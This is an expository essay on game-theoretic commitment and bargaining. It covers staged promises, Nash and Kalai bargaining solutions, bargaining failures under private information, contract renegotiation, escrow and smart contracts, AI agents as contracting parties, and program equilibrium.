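Without the cap, the row player could close the gap at once by promising 2.5 for the same outcome and slightly more than 1 at joint B. These promises would make B dominant for the column player and leave them with about −2.

Carrying out the threat would hurt both players. Suppose the row player stops after four rounds, when joint B pays 6 to the row player and 1 to the column player. Joint B is then an equilibrium that both prefer to joint A, but the plan has them play A and get nothing. This satisfies subgame perfection, because neither can gain by switching alone, but it fails the stricter test that Ellingsen and Paltseva use, which discards an equilibrium if another is better for everyone. If the players would play joint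 B anyway, the row player has a reason to stop early and keep 6. The outcome would still be efficient, so the weakness of the threat affects how the total is divided more than how large it is.

### Why the players may need to destroy payoff

Small steps also work in the contribution game, but not if the players simply build up the earlier 2.5 contract bit by bit. Suppose the cap is 0.5 and, in each round, each player promises to pay the other an additional 0.5 for withholding while the other contributes. After three rounds, a lone contributor gets −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. Joint withholding is then no longer an equilibrium, so it cannot serve as a threat. A player who stopped the negotiation at this point might get 2.5 by withholding while the other contributes.

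If the players promise to destroy the money instead, the threat remains. After five rounds the payoffs are as follows.

| | Column contributes | Column withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Row contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 1.5 |
| **Row withholds** | 1.5, −1 | 0, 0 |

Joint contribution is now an equilibrium, and joint withholding always was. If the players contribute, they destroy nothing. The row player can no longer withhold and pay the column player just over 1 to contribute within one round, because the cap is 0.5.

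In a second theorem, Geffner and colleagues show that players can use destruction alone to reach any outcome of the base game that gives everyone more than the starting equilibrium, and that they receive that outcome's original payoffs. Destruction alone cannot help in the game with payoffs of 10 and −3, because the column player needs to receive a payment.

The same method works when the starting equilibrium involves chance. In one example, two players randomise over three actions, as in rock-paper-scissors, and get 3 each on average. If both played a fourth action, each would get 4, but either could then get 6 by switching to the first. They promise, in steps of $\delta$, to destroy part of that 6 until no more than 4 is left. The random equilibrium never uses the fourth action, so these promises do not affect it. The proof is much harder when the starting equilibrium already uses the target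 actions, because the promises must keep everyone willing to randomise while gradually removing the incentive to deviate from the target.

### The theorem and its exception

Let $W$ be the largest total payoff in a finite game, and $\sigma$ a non-degenerate Nash equilibrium that gives player $i$ an expected payoff of $v_i(\sigma)$. Take any division of the largest total, with $x_i$ going to player $i$, such that

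$$\sum_i x_i = W \quad\text{and}\quad x_i > v_i(\sigma) \ \text{ for every player } i$$

Geffner and colleagues prove that, for any number of players, there is a positive cap $\delta$ for which the staged negotiation has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that gives each player exactly $x_i$. In the contribution game, this result covers every division of 4 that gives both players a positive amount.

An equilibrium is non-degenerate if it meets two conditions. First, every action a player does not use must be strictly worse for them than the ones they do use. Second, where players randomise, the equations that determine the probabilities must have a single solution, which then moves only slightly when the payoffs change slightly. If nobody randomises, the definition requires only that each player would lose by switching. Geffner and colleagues say that the vast majority of equilibria qualify.

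They use this game to show what can go wrong otherwise:

| | Column A | Column B | Column C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row A** | 5, 5 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Row B** | 5, 0 | 9, 2 | 7, 1 |
| **Row C** | 0, 0 | 1, 7 | 6, 6 |

Joint A is an equilibrium, though joint C would give both players more. Joint A is degenerate because either player could switch to B and still get 5. The row player can therefore promise to destroy a tiny amount at joint A, which makes B strictly better for the row player whatever the column player does. The column player could offer to make up the loss, but would then prefer B too. To cover ties, the row player also promises the column player a tiny sum for playing B against A.

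The row player then votes to stop. Both play B, and the row player gets about 9 and the column player about 2. This attack is possible however small the cap is, and the row player prefers it to any deal the theorem would allow, because a division of 12 that gives the column player more than 5 leaves the row player with less than 7.

If joint A paid 5.5 each, a player would lose 0.5 by switching. Geffner and colleagues show that the players could then reach joint C with a cap below 0.25. The exception also applies to the theorem about destroying payoff. The theorem's statement omits the condition, but its proof relies on it, and the row player's attack works when players can only destroy money.

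A smaller cap means a longer negotiation. The number of rounds in the proof is at most proportional to

$$\frac{n \, U_{\max} A_{\max}}{\delta}$$

where $n$ is the number of players, $U_{\max}$ the largest payoff and $A_{\max}$ the largest number of actions any player has. In the six-round example, a cap of 0.1 would require 60 rounds. The theorem does not say how small the cap must be for a given game, and Geffner and colleagues expect that a figure extracted from the proof would usually be far smaller than necessary. They leave a more realistic figure as an open question, along with games in which players do not know each other's payoffs.

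### Whether players would find these equilibria

The theorem shows that good equilibria exist, but not that players will reach one. Geffner and colleagues respond to three doubts about whether they will.

Players might not discover such intricate plans by themselves. Geffner and colleagues answer that their proofs spell the plans out, so players can follow them without inventing them. Players might also disagree about which division to aim for, since everyone wants an agreement but each prefers a larger share. For this problem, the researchers suggest a default, such as an equal split of the gain, that applies when there is no explicit agreement. This helps if somebody can set the default in advance, but players who have to choose it themselves face the same disagreement one step earlier.

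The third doubt is that the negotiation might create new bad equilibria, as one-shot promises can. Geffner and colleagues reply that such equilibria cannot be far from the original ones, because any player can end the negotiation after the first small promises. If the base game has only one equilibrium, every new inefficient equilibrium is worse for all players than some efficient alternative.

This reply limits the damage without guaranteeing the gain. If each player expects the other to stop after the first round, neither can keep the negotiation going alone, and they may end up where they started. Players who complete all five rounds in the contribution game still have to coordinate, because a player who contributes while the other withholds gets −1. The signed 2.5 contract, by contrast, makes contributing safe whatever the other player does.

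Geffner and colleagues acknowledge that convergence is not guaranteed, but say there is ample evidence that rational players tend to avoid inefficient outcomes when their interests align. One explanation they cite is team reasoning, in which people ask what would be best for the group. In experiments by Charness and colleagues, however, many pairs failed to cooperate even after suitable payments.

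### Giving up actions step by step

Deng and Conitzer studied a related process called a disarmament game. Geffner and colleagues describe it as another series of small commitments, in which players give up some of their own strategies instead of promising payments. Players can reach the desired result by giving up strategies gradually, whereas giving up too much at once makes a player vulnerable.

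Suppose each player in the contribution game can bind themselves to a maximum probability of withholding. A player who gave up withholding entirely would get −1 if the other still withheld. Instead, both cut their maximum by a quarter each round, from 100% to 75%, then to about 56%, and so on. If anyone skips a cut, both stop cutting. As the probabilities approach zero, each player's expected payoff approaches 2. A player who skips the first cut ends up with 1, and one who skips a later cut also gets less than 2.

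Larger cuts would break the arrangement. If both players were supposed to cut from 50% to 25%, a player who stayed at 50% while the other complied would get about 2.13.

The process also cannot have a known last round. Withholding is still dominant in the contribution game, so a player would refuse a final cut that earned nothing in return, and players would then refuse each earlier cut for the same reason. Staged payments can end after a fixed number of rounds because they change the payoffs until contributing is an equilibrium.

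## Dividing the gain, and why bargaining can fail

In the contribution game, a signed contract can produce any division of 4 that leaves neither player below 0. Both players contribute under all of these contracts, so they disagree only about how much one should pay the other.

### Splitting the gain equally

A standard answer comes from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash, who also gave the Nash equilibrium its name, described a bargaining situation by the payoffs the players can reach by agreeing and their disagreement payoffs, $d_1$ and $d_2$. His solution is the pair of payoffs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with the largest product of gains:

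$$(x_1 - d_1)(x_2 - d_2)$$

Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions. The players leave no joint gain unused, and players in identical positions get the same. The agreement also stays the same if one player's payoffs are measured on a different scale, or if the players lose options they would not have chosen.

With transferable utility, the players' gains add up to a fixed amount, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Each player therefore gets their disagreement payoff plus half the total gain from agreeing. In the contribution game, the total gain is 4 and both disagreement payoffs are 0, so each player gets 2. The plain 2.5 contract produces this split without any fixed payment.

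A player who could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer would get 4 and leave the other with 0. Nash rules out that kind of advantage by assuming the players are equally skilled at bargaining. He also assumes they are highly rational and know each other's tastes.

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model connects the two results. The players take turns proposing a division until one of them accepts, and delay reduces the value of any agreement. The proposer has to offer what the other player could get by refusing and proposing next. If each round of delay reduces both players' payoffs by 10%, the proposer's payoff $x$ satisfies $x = 4 - 0.9x$, so the proposer gets about 2.11 and the other gets 1.89. As the loss per round shrinks toward zero, the split approaches 2 each. A less patient player gets a smaller share, so if the responder loses 20% per round and the proposer still loses 10%, the proposer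 gets about 2.86.

### Threats chosen in advance

So far, the disagreement payoffs have come from an equilibrium of the base game. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) lets players influence them. Each player first commits to a threat, which is the action they will take if negotiation fails. The players then divide the gain according to the bargaining solution, using the payoffs from these threats as the disagreement payoffs.

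Let $W$ be the largest total payoff, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ the payoffs if both players carry out their threats. Player 1 gets

$$t_1 + \frac{W - t_1 - t_2}{2} = \frac{W}{2} + \frac{t_1 - t_2}{2}$$

The threats therefore matter only through the difference $t_1 - t_2$. Player 1 wants this difference to be as large as possible and player 2 wants it to be as small as possible, so they choose their threats in a zero-sum game. This game has a value $V$. Player 1 can keep the expected difference from falling below $V$, and player 2 can keep it from rising above $V$, though they may need to randomise to do so. Player 1 ends up with $(W+V)/2$ and player 2 with $(W-V)/2$.

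In the contribution game, the row player's payoff minus the column player's is as follows.

| | Column contributes | Column withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Row contributes** | 0 | −5 |
| **Row withholds** | 5 | 0 |

Both players threaten to withhold, the value is 0, and each gets 2. They would also have withheld without a contract.

In the lopsided game of Chicken, both drivers threaten to go straight, because going straight improves a driver's payoff relative to the other's, whatever the other does. If they carried out these threats, each would get −10. The difference between their payoffs would be 0, so they split the largest possible total, 3, equally. The row player swerves, the column player goes straight, and the column player pays the row player 0.5, which leaves each with 1.5. If the drivers instead expected to play an equilibrium of the base game after a disagreement, the division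 would be either 1 and 2 or 2.5 and 0.5, depending on which equilibrium they expected. Nash's model gives a single division only because both drivers can commit in advance to going straight after a disagreement, even though neither would want to crash when the time came.

### The cooperative-competitive value

Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, reach the same division by splitting the game into two parts. If $A$ and $B$ are the two players' payoff tables, then

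$$(A, B) = \left(\frac{A+B}{2}, \frac{A+B}{2}\right) + \left(\frac{A-B}{2}, \frac{B-A}{2}\right)$$

In the first part, the players have identical payoffs and choose the best outcome. The second part is zero-sum. A player's cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, is the best payoff from the first part plus that player's value in the second. In the contribution game, each player's coco value is 2 + 0 = 2.

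*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) illustrates this with two hot-dog vendors. Each chooses between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1. If they choose the same place, they split its customers equally.

| | Vendor 2 at airport | Vendor 2 at beach |
|---|---|---|
| **Vendor 1 at airport** | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
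| **Vendor 1 at beach** | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Without an agreement, both vendors go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. If they can make a binding agreement but not pay each other, under Nash's solution they toss a coin to decide who gets the beach, for average earnings of $420 and $140. With payments, vendor 1 always takes the beach and pays vendor 2 $160 to stay at the airport, so they earn $440 and $240.

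Kalai and Kalai point out that the solutions of Nash, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten generally differ but coincide when players can make such payments. They also show that the coco value is the only value that meets a few conditions, one of which is that losing an action can never help a player.

That condition matters when two neighbours share a lawn and only the first has a working sprinkler. Watering is worth 1 to the first neighbour and 5 to the second, and a dry lawn is worth nothing to either. The coco value gives each of them 3, so the second pays the first 2. But the first would water the lawn anyway, so the second could refuse to negotiate and get 5.

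Kalai and Kalai (2011) defend the equal split in the working-paper version of their article. The first neighbour could just as well be the one to walk away, leaving the gardener irrevocable instructions to water only if the second neighbour pays 4. This would reverse the payoffs to 5 and 1, and they argue that a fair solution has to balance such competing commitments. The equal split also gives neither neighbour a reason to break their own sprinkler. They concede that if the first neighbour owns the lawn and the second just enjoys looking at it, payoffs of 1 and 5 may be more reasonable.

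### Paying to make disagreement worse

A threat helps only if carrying it out would hurt the other player more than the player making it. In another of Kalai and Kalai's examples, player 1 can choose an outcome worth 2 to each player or retaliate and reduce player 2's payoff to 0. If retaliating doesn't lower player 1's own payoff, the coco value is 3 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. If it lowers player 1's payoff by 1, player 1 gets 2.5. If it lowers player 1's payoff by more than 2, the threat has no effect and each player gets 2.

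Player 1 pays that cost only if the negotiation fails. But a player may also spend money beforehand to make disagreement worse for the other side, because each unit taken off the other side's disagreement payoff gains the player half a unit in the final division. For example, a firm might prepare a lawsuit, or a union might build up a strike fund.

Suppose the row player in the contribution game can spend 1 before the negotiation on preparations that will reduce the column player's payoff by 4 if they reach no deal. The disagreement payoffs are then −1 and −4, and an agreement would leave 3 to share. Agreeing raises the total from −5 to 3, a gain of 8, so each player gets 4 more than their disagreement payoff. The row player ends up with 3 and the column player with 0. The row player's payoff is 1 higher than it would have been without the preparations, even though they are never used.

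If the column player can do the same, the choice of whether to prepare becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if neither prepares and 1 if both do. A player who prepares alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Preparing is therefore the dominant strategy, so both prepare and lose half of the 4 they could have shared, even though they reach an agreement and never carry out a threat.

Players can also spend money to improve their own alternatives. Kalai and Kalai consider a manufacturer who can sell either to a distributor or to an outside buyer. Over a range of prices, the manufacturer gets 50 cents more from the distributor for each extra dollar the outside buyer would pay, even though the outside sale never takes place.

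### When one side does not know the other's cost

The players may also fail to agree, especially if one knows something about themselves that the other does not. Suppose the row player would gain 10 if the column player took some action. The action costs the column player either 2 or 8, with equal probability, and only the column player knows which. The row player can make one offer.

The column player always accepts an offer of 8, which leaves the row player with 2. The column player accepts an offer of 2 only if the cost is low, which happens half the time. The row player then keeps 8, for an average of 4, and therefore offers 2 or slightly more. When the cost is high, the column player refuses, although the action would have created a gain of 2. The average total gain is 4 instead of 5.

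Asking about the cost does not help, because a column player with a cost of 2 would claim a cost of 8. The row player could try to separate the two types by paying 8 to anyone who claims the high cost, but going ahead with the deal only with probability $q$. A low-cost player would then expect to gain $6q$ by lying, so the row player would have to pay them an extra $6q$ to tell the truth. This extra payment costs $3q$ on average, and the additional deals bring in only $q$, so the row player does best with $q = 0$.

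The deal fails here because of who makes the offer. If the column player made the offer, they could ask for just under 10, and the row player would always accept. A fixed price of 9 would also work, since both players know that it is more than the cost and less than the benefit.

When both sides have private information, there may be no procedure that always works. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for a seller and a buyer of a single item, under the following conditions:

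- Each knows their own valuation but not the other's.
- The valuations are independent of each other and can fall anywhere in two overlapping ranges, so it is uncertain whether a sale would be efficient.
- Both care only about their average gain, and either can walk away after learning their own valuation.
- Nobody outside the deal adds money.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the buyer and seller trade exactly when the buyer values the item more.

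Suppose the buyer's and seller's valuations can each be anywhere from 0 to 100. If the buyer pays the seller's valuation and the seller receives the buyer's, the buyer has no reason to understate their valuation and the seller has no reason to overstate theirs. But each then gets the entire gain from the trade, so the seller receives more than the buyer pays, and somebody has to cover the difference. Entry fees cannot cover it, because a buyer with a valuation near 0 or a seller with one near 100 expects to gain almost nothing from taking part and would refuse to pay. Any other efficient procedure has the same shortage.

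If all valuations in the range are equally likely, the best possible procedure leads to a sale only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 25. It captures about 84% of the potential gain.

The problem is easier to solve if the private information is revealed later. Kalai and Kalai describe a manufacturer who knows what an item costs to make and a distributor who knows what it will sell for. If both figures can be checked after the sale, the two can agree to split the actual profit, and neither gains by lying. A row player who could verify the column player's cost could likewise offer to reimburse it, and would earn 5 on average instead of 4. Kalai and Kalai acknowledge that accountants often struggle to establish such figures, and others may never be able to observe some values, such as the pleasure of owning a work of art.

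Players may also disagree about what will happen without a deal. In one of Kalai and Kalai's examples, two professional wrestlers compete for a prize of $1,000 and can earn another $500 between them by choreographing a good show. If each believes they have an 80% chance of winning a real fight, each will want at least $800 to give it up, and the combined $1,500 is not enough for both. Kalai and Kalai suggest that the wrestlers first hold a private bout, with $1,250 going to the winner and $250 to the loser. Each then expects $1,050, so both prefer this to a real fight.

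### Demands that neither side can withdraw

Bargaining can fail even when nothing is hidden. A union leader, for example, may promise members never to accept less than a certain wage, so that the leader would lose their position by giving way. If only one player in the contribution game is committed to getting at least 3, the other does best to accept 1, but if both are committed to 3, they reach no deal and both get 0.

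Each player would avoid committing if they knew the other had already committed. But they may have to decide at the same time, and commitments do not always hold. Suppose each commitment independently has a 40% chance of holding, and a player whose commitment fails can bargain freely. If neither commitment holds, they split the total equally. Against an opponent who doesn't try to commit, a player gets an average of 2.4 by trying and 2 by not trying. Against an opponent who tries, the player gets an average of 1.68 by trying and 1.6 by not trying. Both players therefore try to commit, and 16% of the time both commitments hold and they lose the deal.

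In *Back to Bargaining Basics*, Rasmusen models a similar risk, where tougher bargaining brings a larger share but makes a breakdown more likely. Rasmusen argues that the player with the larger share also loses more from a breakdown, and so has less reason to be tough. In this model, the risk of breakdown pushes the players towards an equal split.

### Coasean bargaining in the laboratory

In 1982, Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer published an early experiment testing Coase's claim, including with groups of more than two bargainers. *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights* (Bar-Gill and Engel, 2015) cites it among the experiments on Coasean bargaining, most of which found efficient agreements, and as evidence that people often reject offers that leave them less than half of the gain. But a 2007 meta-study that the paper also cites found inefficient outcomes in 31% of 2,052 bargaining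 pairs, though some of the experiments deliberately made bargaining costly.

Bar-Gill and Engel (2016) ran an experiment to test whether people need property rights to reach an efficient deal or whether enforceable contracts are enough. Participants were paired, and each received 40 units of experimental money. An item was worth 30 units to one member of the pair (the user) and nothing to the other (the proposer). The proposer could name a price for letting the user have the item, and the user could accept or refuse.

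The researchers compared three situations. In the first, the proposer owned the item and could sell it. In the second, the user started with the item, but the proposer could take it if they reached no deal. In the third, the user also started with it, but it was destroyed if they reached no deal.

| | Average price demanded | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposer owns the item** | 20.97 | 28 of 36 |
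| **Proposer may take the item** | 19.97 | 28 of 36 |
| **Item is destroyed without a deal** | 19.03 | 28 of 33 |

The last row leaves out three offers in which the proposer would have received the item and paid the user for it.

If people cared only about money, the proposer would ask for almost 30 in all three situations and the user would accept. Nash's bargaining solution gives a price of 15, since neither side gains anything without a deal. The average demands fell between these predictions. Individual demands peaked at 15 and 20, and users were very likely to reject demands above 20.

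Bar-Gill and Engel attribute the failures to uncertainty about fairness. Everyone knew what the item was worth, but the proposer did not know what price the user would consider unfair. As with the cost of 2 or 8, a higher demand earns more if the other person accepts but makes refusal more likely.

Bar-Gill and Engel found no significant difference in prices or acceptance between the three situations. With 36 pairs in each, they could reliably detect only fairly large effects (about 0.6 standard deviations or more). They then tried to make ownership feel more important. When the instructions called taking "stealing", acceptance dropped from 78% to 64%, but the drop was not statistically significant. When the original holder had to earn the item by counting digits in tables, 83% of pairs made a deal if the proposer owned it and 64% if the proposer could take it, a difference that was only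 weakly significant. Combining the earned item with the word "stealing" lowered the average demand to 17.91, but 79% of pairs still made a deal.

Proposers often carried out the threat to take the item, even though the item was worth nothing to them. Across all versions where taking was possible, they took it in 27 of the 39 cases in which the user refused to pay.

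## Enforcing the contract, and committing without payments

Any agreed division of the gain means little if one player can ignore it afterwards. A commitment problem arises when a player would benefit from making a promise that others believe, but would also benefit from breaking it later. In the contribution game, each player would promise to contribute in return for the other's contribution, but would then prefer to withhold their own.

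### Investing first, and growing stronger later

One common version is the hold-up problem. Suppose a supplier can spend 6 on tools to make a part that is worth 10 to one customer and nothing to anyone else. The customer promises to pay 8, so each would gain 2. But the supplier can't recover the 6 after buying the tools. If the customer then insists on a new price and they split the 10 equally, the supplier gets 5 and loses 1 overall. A supplier who foresees this doesn't buy the tools, and both miss out on the gain.

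Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, finds a similar problem between states. Both sides lose something by fighting, so some settlement should leave both better off. One of his explanations for why states still fight is that a state may have an incentive to break the settlement. He applies this to preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one before it becomes too strong.

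For example, suppose two states dispute territory that will yield 10 this year and 90 over all later years. A war costs each side 10 and settles ownership permanently. The declining state has an 80% chance of winning a war now, but only a 20% chance from next year. Fighting now gives it 80 − 10 = 70 on average and gives the rising state 20 − 10 = 10, so both would prefer to settle for 80 and 20. Next year, however, the rising state could expect 72 − 10 = 62 from fighting over the remaining 90, so it would leave the declining state no more than 28. Even if the rising state gave up all of this year's 10, the declining state would get at most 38, so it attacks now.

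In principle, the same kind of contract solves both problems. The customer would owe the supplier the full 8 on delivery, and the rising state would owe a large sum if it demanded more than its 20. A court can make the customer pay, but no court can reliably collect from a powerful state. Fearon argues that the lack of a central authority doesn't explain war by itself, since states could still look for a deal. The lack of an authority matters when states can't reach a deal because they can't write enforceable contracts.

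### What an enforcer has to see and be able to take

A payment contract needs someone to enforce it, evidence that the enforcer can read, and parties with something to lose.

The evidence available to an enforcer limits what players can usefully promise. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, call a commitment "ex post verifiable" if others can tell from watching the game whether a player kept it. A promise to pay if a certain observable outcome occurs is ex post verifiable, and so is a promise never to take a certain action. A promise that a representative will pursue particular goals is harder to check, because others would need to know how the representative makes decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider ex post verifiability close to necessary for any outside enforcement.

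Enforcement also requires that the parties have enough to lose. A customer who has only 5 left when the part arrives cannot pay 8, even if a court orders it. When a party can't pay, another kind of penalty can sometimes be used instead. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), agents based on language models play a board game and sign contracts to give each other coloured chips. If an agent owes a chip it no longer has, its score immediately drops to zero. This penalty is severe for an agent that is doing well, but it doesn't deter one that already expects to score zero.

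### Tearing up a penalty

Two people can usually cancel a contract if both want to. Dewatripont and Maskin note in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* that courts typically don't interfere when the parties agree to replace a contract. The recipient of a payment would refuse to waive it, but both parties may gain by waiving a penalty that destroys money.

In the staged version of the contribution game, each player promises to destroy 2.5 of their own payoff if they withhold while the other contributes. Suppose the row player withholds and the column player contributes. Before the penalty, their payoffs are 4 and −1. The penalty would reduce the row player's payoff to 1.5 without helping the column player, so both would rather cancel it and share the 2.5. With an equal split, the row player gets 2.75 and the column player gets 0.25. The row player would have received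 only 2 by contributing, so the penalty no longer deters withholding.

A larger penalty may still deter the row player from withholding. If the players split a cancelled penalty of $F$ equally, the row player gets $4 - F/2$ by withholding, which is less than 2 when $F$ exceeds 4. Without renegotiation, any penalty above 2 would be enough. But if the row player can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer after withholding, they can keep almost all of the 4, so no penalty of this kind will deter them.

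Maskin and Moore (1999), in *Implementation and Renegotiation*, study this difficulty for contracts in general. In their example, two agents want outcome *a* in one situation and *b* in another, but cannot prove to an enforcer which situation has arisen, so they let agent 2 choose. In the first situation, agent 2 prefers *a* to *b* and would choose *a* if the choice were final. But agent 2 likes a third outcome, *c*, best, and both agents prefer *c* to *b*. If the agents would replace *b* with *c*, agent 2 can choose *b* in order to get *c*. If they would replace *b* with *a*, the arrangement still works. Whether the contract works therefore depends on how the agents would renegotiate if agent 2 chose *b* in the first situation.

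Maskin and Moore disagree about how far this problem limits rational people. Maskin and Jean Tirole have argued that fully rational parties should be able to bind themselves not to renegotiate, while Moore and Oliver Hart have argued against this.

One remedy is to pay the penalty to an outsider instead of destroying it. The economists Baliga and Sjöström point out that such a fine is a transfer, so renegotiation isn't an issue. An outsider who is owed 2.5 will not give it up without getting something in return.

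But the outsider may want the players to break their agreement. Suppose the row player owes the outsider 2.5 for withholding while the column player contributes. The outsider can secretly offer the row player 1 to withhold. The row player then gets 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 instead of 2, the outsider gains 1.5, and the column player gets −1. A larger fine would not prevent this, because the row player and the outsider together get 4 if the row player withholds and 2 if the row player contributes. If the row player owes the fine to the column player instead, the two players lose by breaking the agreement, because their total falls from 4 to 3.

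Renegotiation can also weaken threats about how players will behave. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, point out that players may not carry out a punishment that also hurts the punisher. They find that this reduces how much cooperation players can sustain in many repeated games. The threat behind Geffner and colleagues' staged promises has the same weakness.

### Events the contract does not mention

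If a contract covered everything that might happen, the ability to renegotiate it later could only reduce what the parties expected to gain at signing, because, as Dewatripont and Maskin explain, they could have written any useful change into the original. But real contracts leave things out, and *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* lists the usual explanations: contingencies are hard to foresee, costly to write down and costly for a court to enforce.

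Suppose a customer agrees to pay 8 for a part that costs the supplier 2 to make. Before the supplier starts, the customer's needs change, and the part is now worth only 1 to the customer. If they carry out the contract, the supplier gains 6 and the customer loses 7. If the customer instead pays 6.5 to cancel the order, each is better off by 0.5. A ban on renegotiation would protect penalties that destroy money, but it would also force the supplier to make a part that costs more than it is worth.

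In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare the goals that designers give an AI system to an incomplete contract, since neither can list everything that matters. They argue that contracts between people work partly because law and culture supply terms that nobody wrote down. A person hired to move boxes, for example, knows not to knock over a vase on the way, even if nobody says so.

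Wyse and colleagues try two ways of recording an agreement between language-model agents. In one, a program stores a list of board squares, with who must provide a chip for each, and makes the transfers automatically. In the other, a separate language model rereads the whole negotiation at each turn and decides whether the agreement covers the proposed move. The list is clear about the squares on it but doesn't cover any the agents forgot. The separate model can interpret a vague agreement, but the agents then have to predict its interpretation.

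### Deposits and smart contracts

Escrow deals with the risk that a party will be unable or unwilling to pay. Before play, each party leaves a deposit with a neutral third party, who pays it out according to what happens. For the 2.5 contract, each player would deposit 2.5 and get it back unless they withheld while the other contributed.

A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain (a shared digital ledger that no single user controls), can take the place of the third party. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025) describes how people can deposit money in such a program and fix in advance how it will respond to other people's choices. Nobody can change the program once it is running, so the commitment is as secure as the network. But the program can respond only to facts that reach it in a form it can process, so it can check whether someone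 paid a deposit but not whether a builder did good work.

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) compares two escrow programs that handle this limitation differently. In the first, which is for digital goods, the seller begins by publishing a hash of the item, a short code calculated from its contents. If the buyer later disputes the delivery, the program recalculates the code from what the seller delivered. If the two codes match, the buyer loses a deposit for making a false complaint.

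The second program can handle goods that a computer cannot inspect. If the buyer complains, the seller can give up the payment or contest the complaint. If the seller contests it, an outside judge decides who is honest, and both sides will have put down deposits by then. The judge is expensive and sometimes wrong, but is needed only when there is a dispute. Both designs make honest trade an equilibrium when the deposits are suitable, but only the second stays reliable if the buyer and seller can deploy further contracts of their own.

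### The advantage of committing first

In *Game theory on the blockchain*, Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021) represent a smart contract as a way for a player to remove some of their own future moves, which can make an empty threat believable. In an example from Landis and Schwartzbach, one player has a coin and can keep it or give it to another player, who can then trigger nuclear annihilation. Without contracts, the first player keeps the coin because the second would never carry out the threat. If the second player can first deploy a program that triggers annihilation unless they receive the coin, the first player hands it over.

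When both players can deploy programs, the one who goes first can also respond to the other's program. Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate this with the secret letters in which British prime ministers tell submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. An enemy that knew the letter ordered retaliation would have a reason not to attack. But if the enemy had already committed to attacking if the letter ordered retaliation, a prime minister who knew this could no longer use the letter as a deterrent. According to Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, being able to deploy a contract first is never a disadvantage, because a player can always deploy an empty one.

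The same reasoning reveals a weakness in the first escrow program. Suppose the item is worth 16 to the buyer, the price is 10 and the buyer's deposit is 4. If the seller sends the correct item, the buyer gains 16 − 10 = 6 by accepting it and 16 − 10 − 4 = 2 by falsely disputing it. If the seller sends the wrong item, the buyer disputes it, gets a refund and ends up with 0. The seller deploys a program that will send the wrong item unless the buyer first commits to disputing the delivery. The buyer commits to the dispute, knowing they will lose it, because they prefer 2 to 0.

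The seller gains nothing from this, since they receive the price and recover their deposit either way. Landis and Schwartzbach assume that the seller will harm the buyer when doing so costs nothing. The attack also requires a buyer who can commit. A buyer who cannot deploy a program has no way to satisfy the seller's demand, and the seller has already sent the item by the time the buyer accepts or disputes the delivery. In the second escrow program, a false complaint might lead the judge to rule against an honest seller, so the seller has no reason to provoke one.

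Other commitments of this kind can benefit the people who make them. Landis and Schwartzbach describe their earlier work on users who pay an operator to include their transactions in a blockchain's next block. The user who commits first gets their transaction included free, and the others enter a lottery for the remaining space. All the users benefit, but the operator loses its fees. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) finds that a commitment can also change the outcome of a model market in which an impatient buyer faces two or more vendors.

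The designer of an escrow program should check what happens if the users can make further commitments in any order. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that a game unaffected by a given number of such commitments is also unaffected by fewer. Checking is computationally intractable in general, but it is manageable for two players who take turns and can see all earlier moves.

### When an AI agent signs

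A contract signed by an AI agent is useful only if someone can enforce it. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. The obligations fall on the people or companies that use the agents. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

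Someone trying to collect must therefore be able to find out who is behind an agent. Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call the link between an agent and a legally responsible person or company "identity binding". Reputation is a weak substitute because, as Wyse and colleagues point out, people can start and stop AI agents at will, so an agent may not have a stable reputation to protect.

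If nobody can identify the owner, the other side can ask for a deposit. In the contribution game, the deposit would have to exceed 2, like the penalty in a signed contract. An agent that signs several contracts at once would need a separate deposit for each. Otherwise, it could break them all and lose only one deposit.

### Programs that read each other's code

Players can also use software to commit without making payments. In Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. In the contribution game, both could submit a program that contributes if the other program's text is identical to its own and withholds otherwise. Both programs then contribute, and each player gets 2. A player who switches to a different program gets at most 0, because the other player's program withholds.

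This particular program is fragile, because an extra space in one copy would make both withhold. The players also have to be sure that the code they read is the code that will run. People who make their own decisions have no code to show, so they cannot prove in this way what they will do.

A folk theorem shows that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) summarises several folk theorems about commitment, including Tennenholtz's and a 2010 theorem by Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet. With suitable commitments, players can reach any payoffs the base game can produce, as long as each player gets at least what they could guarantee alone.

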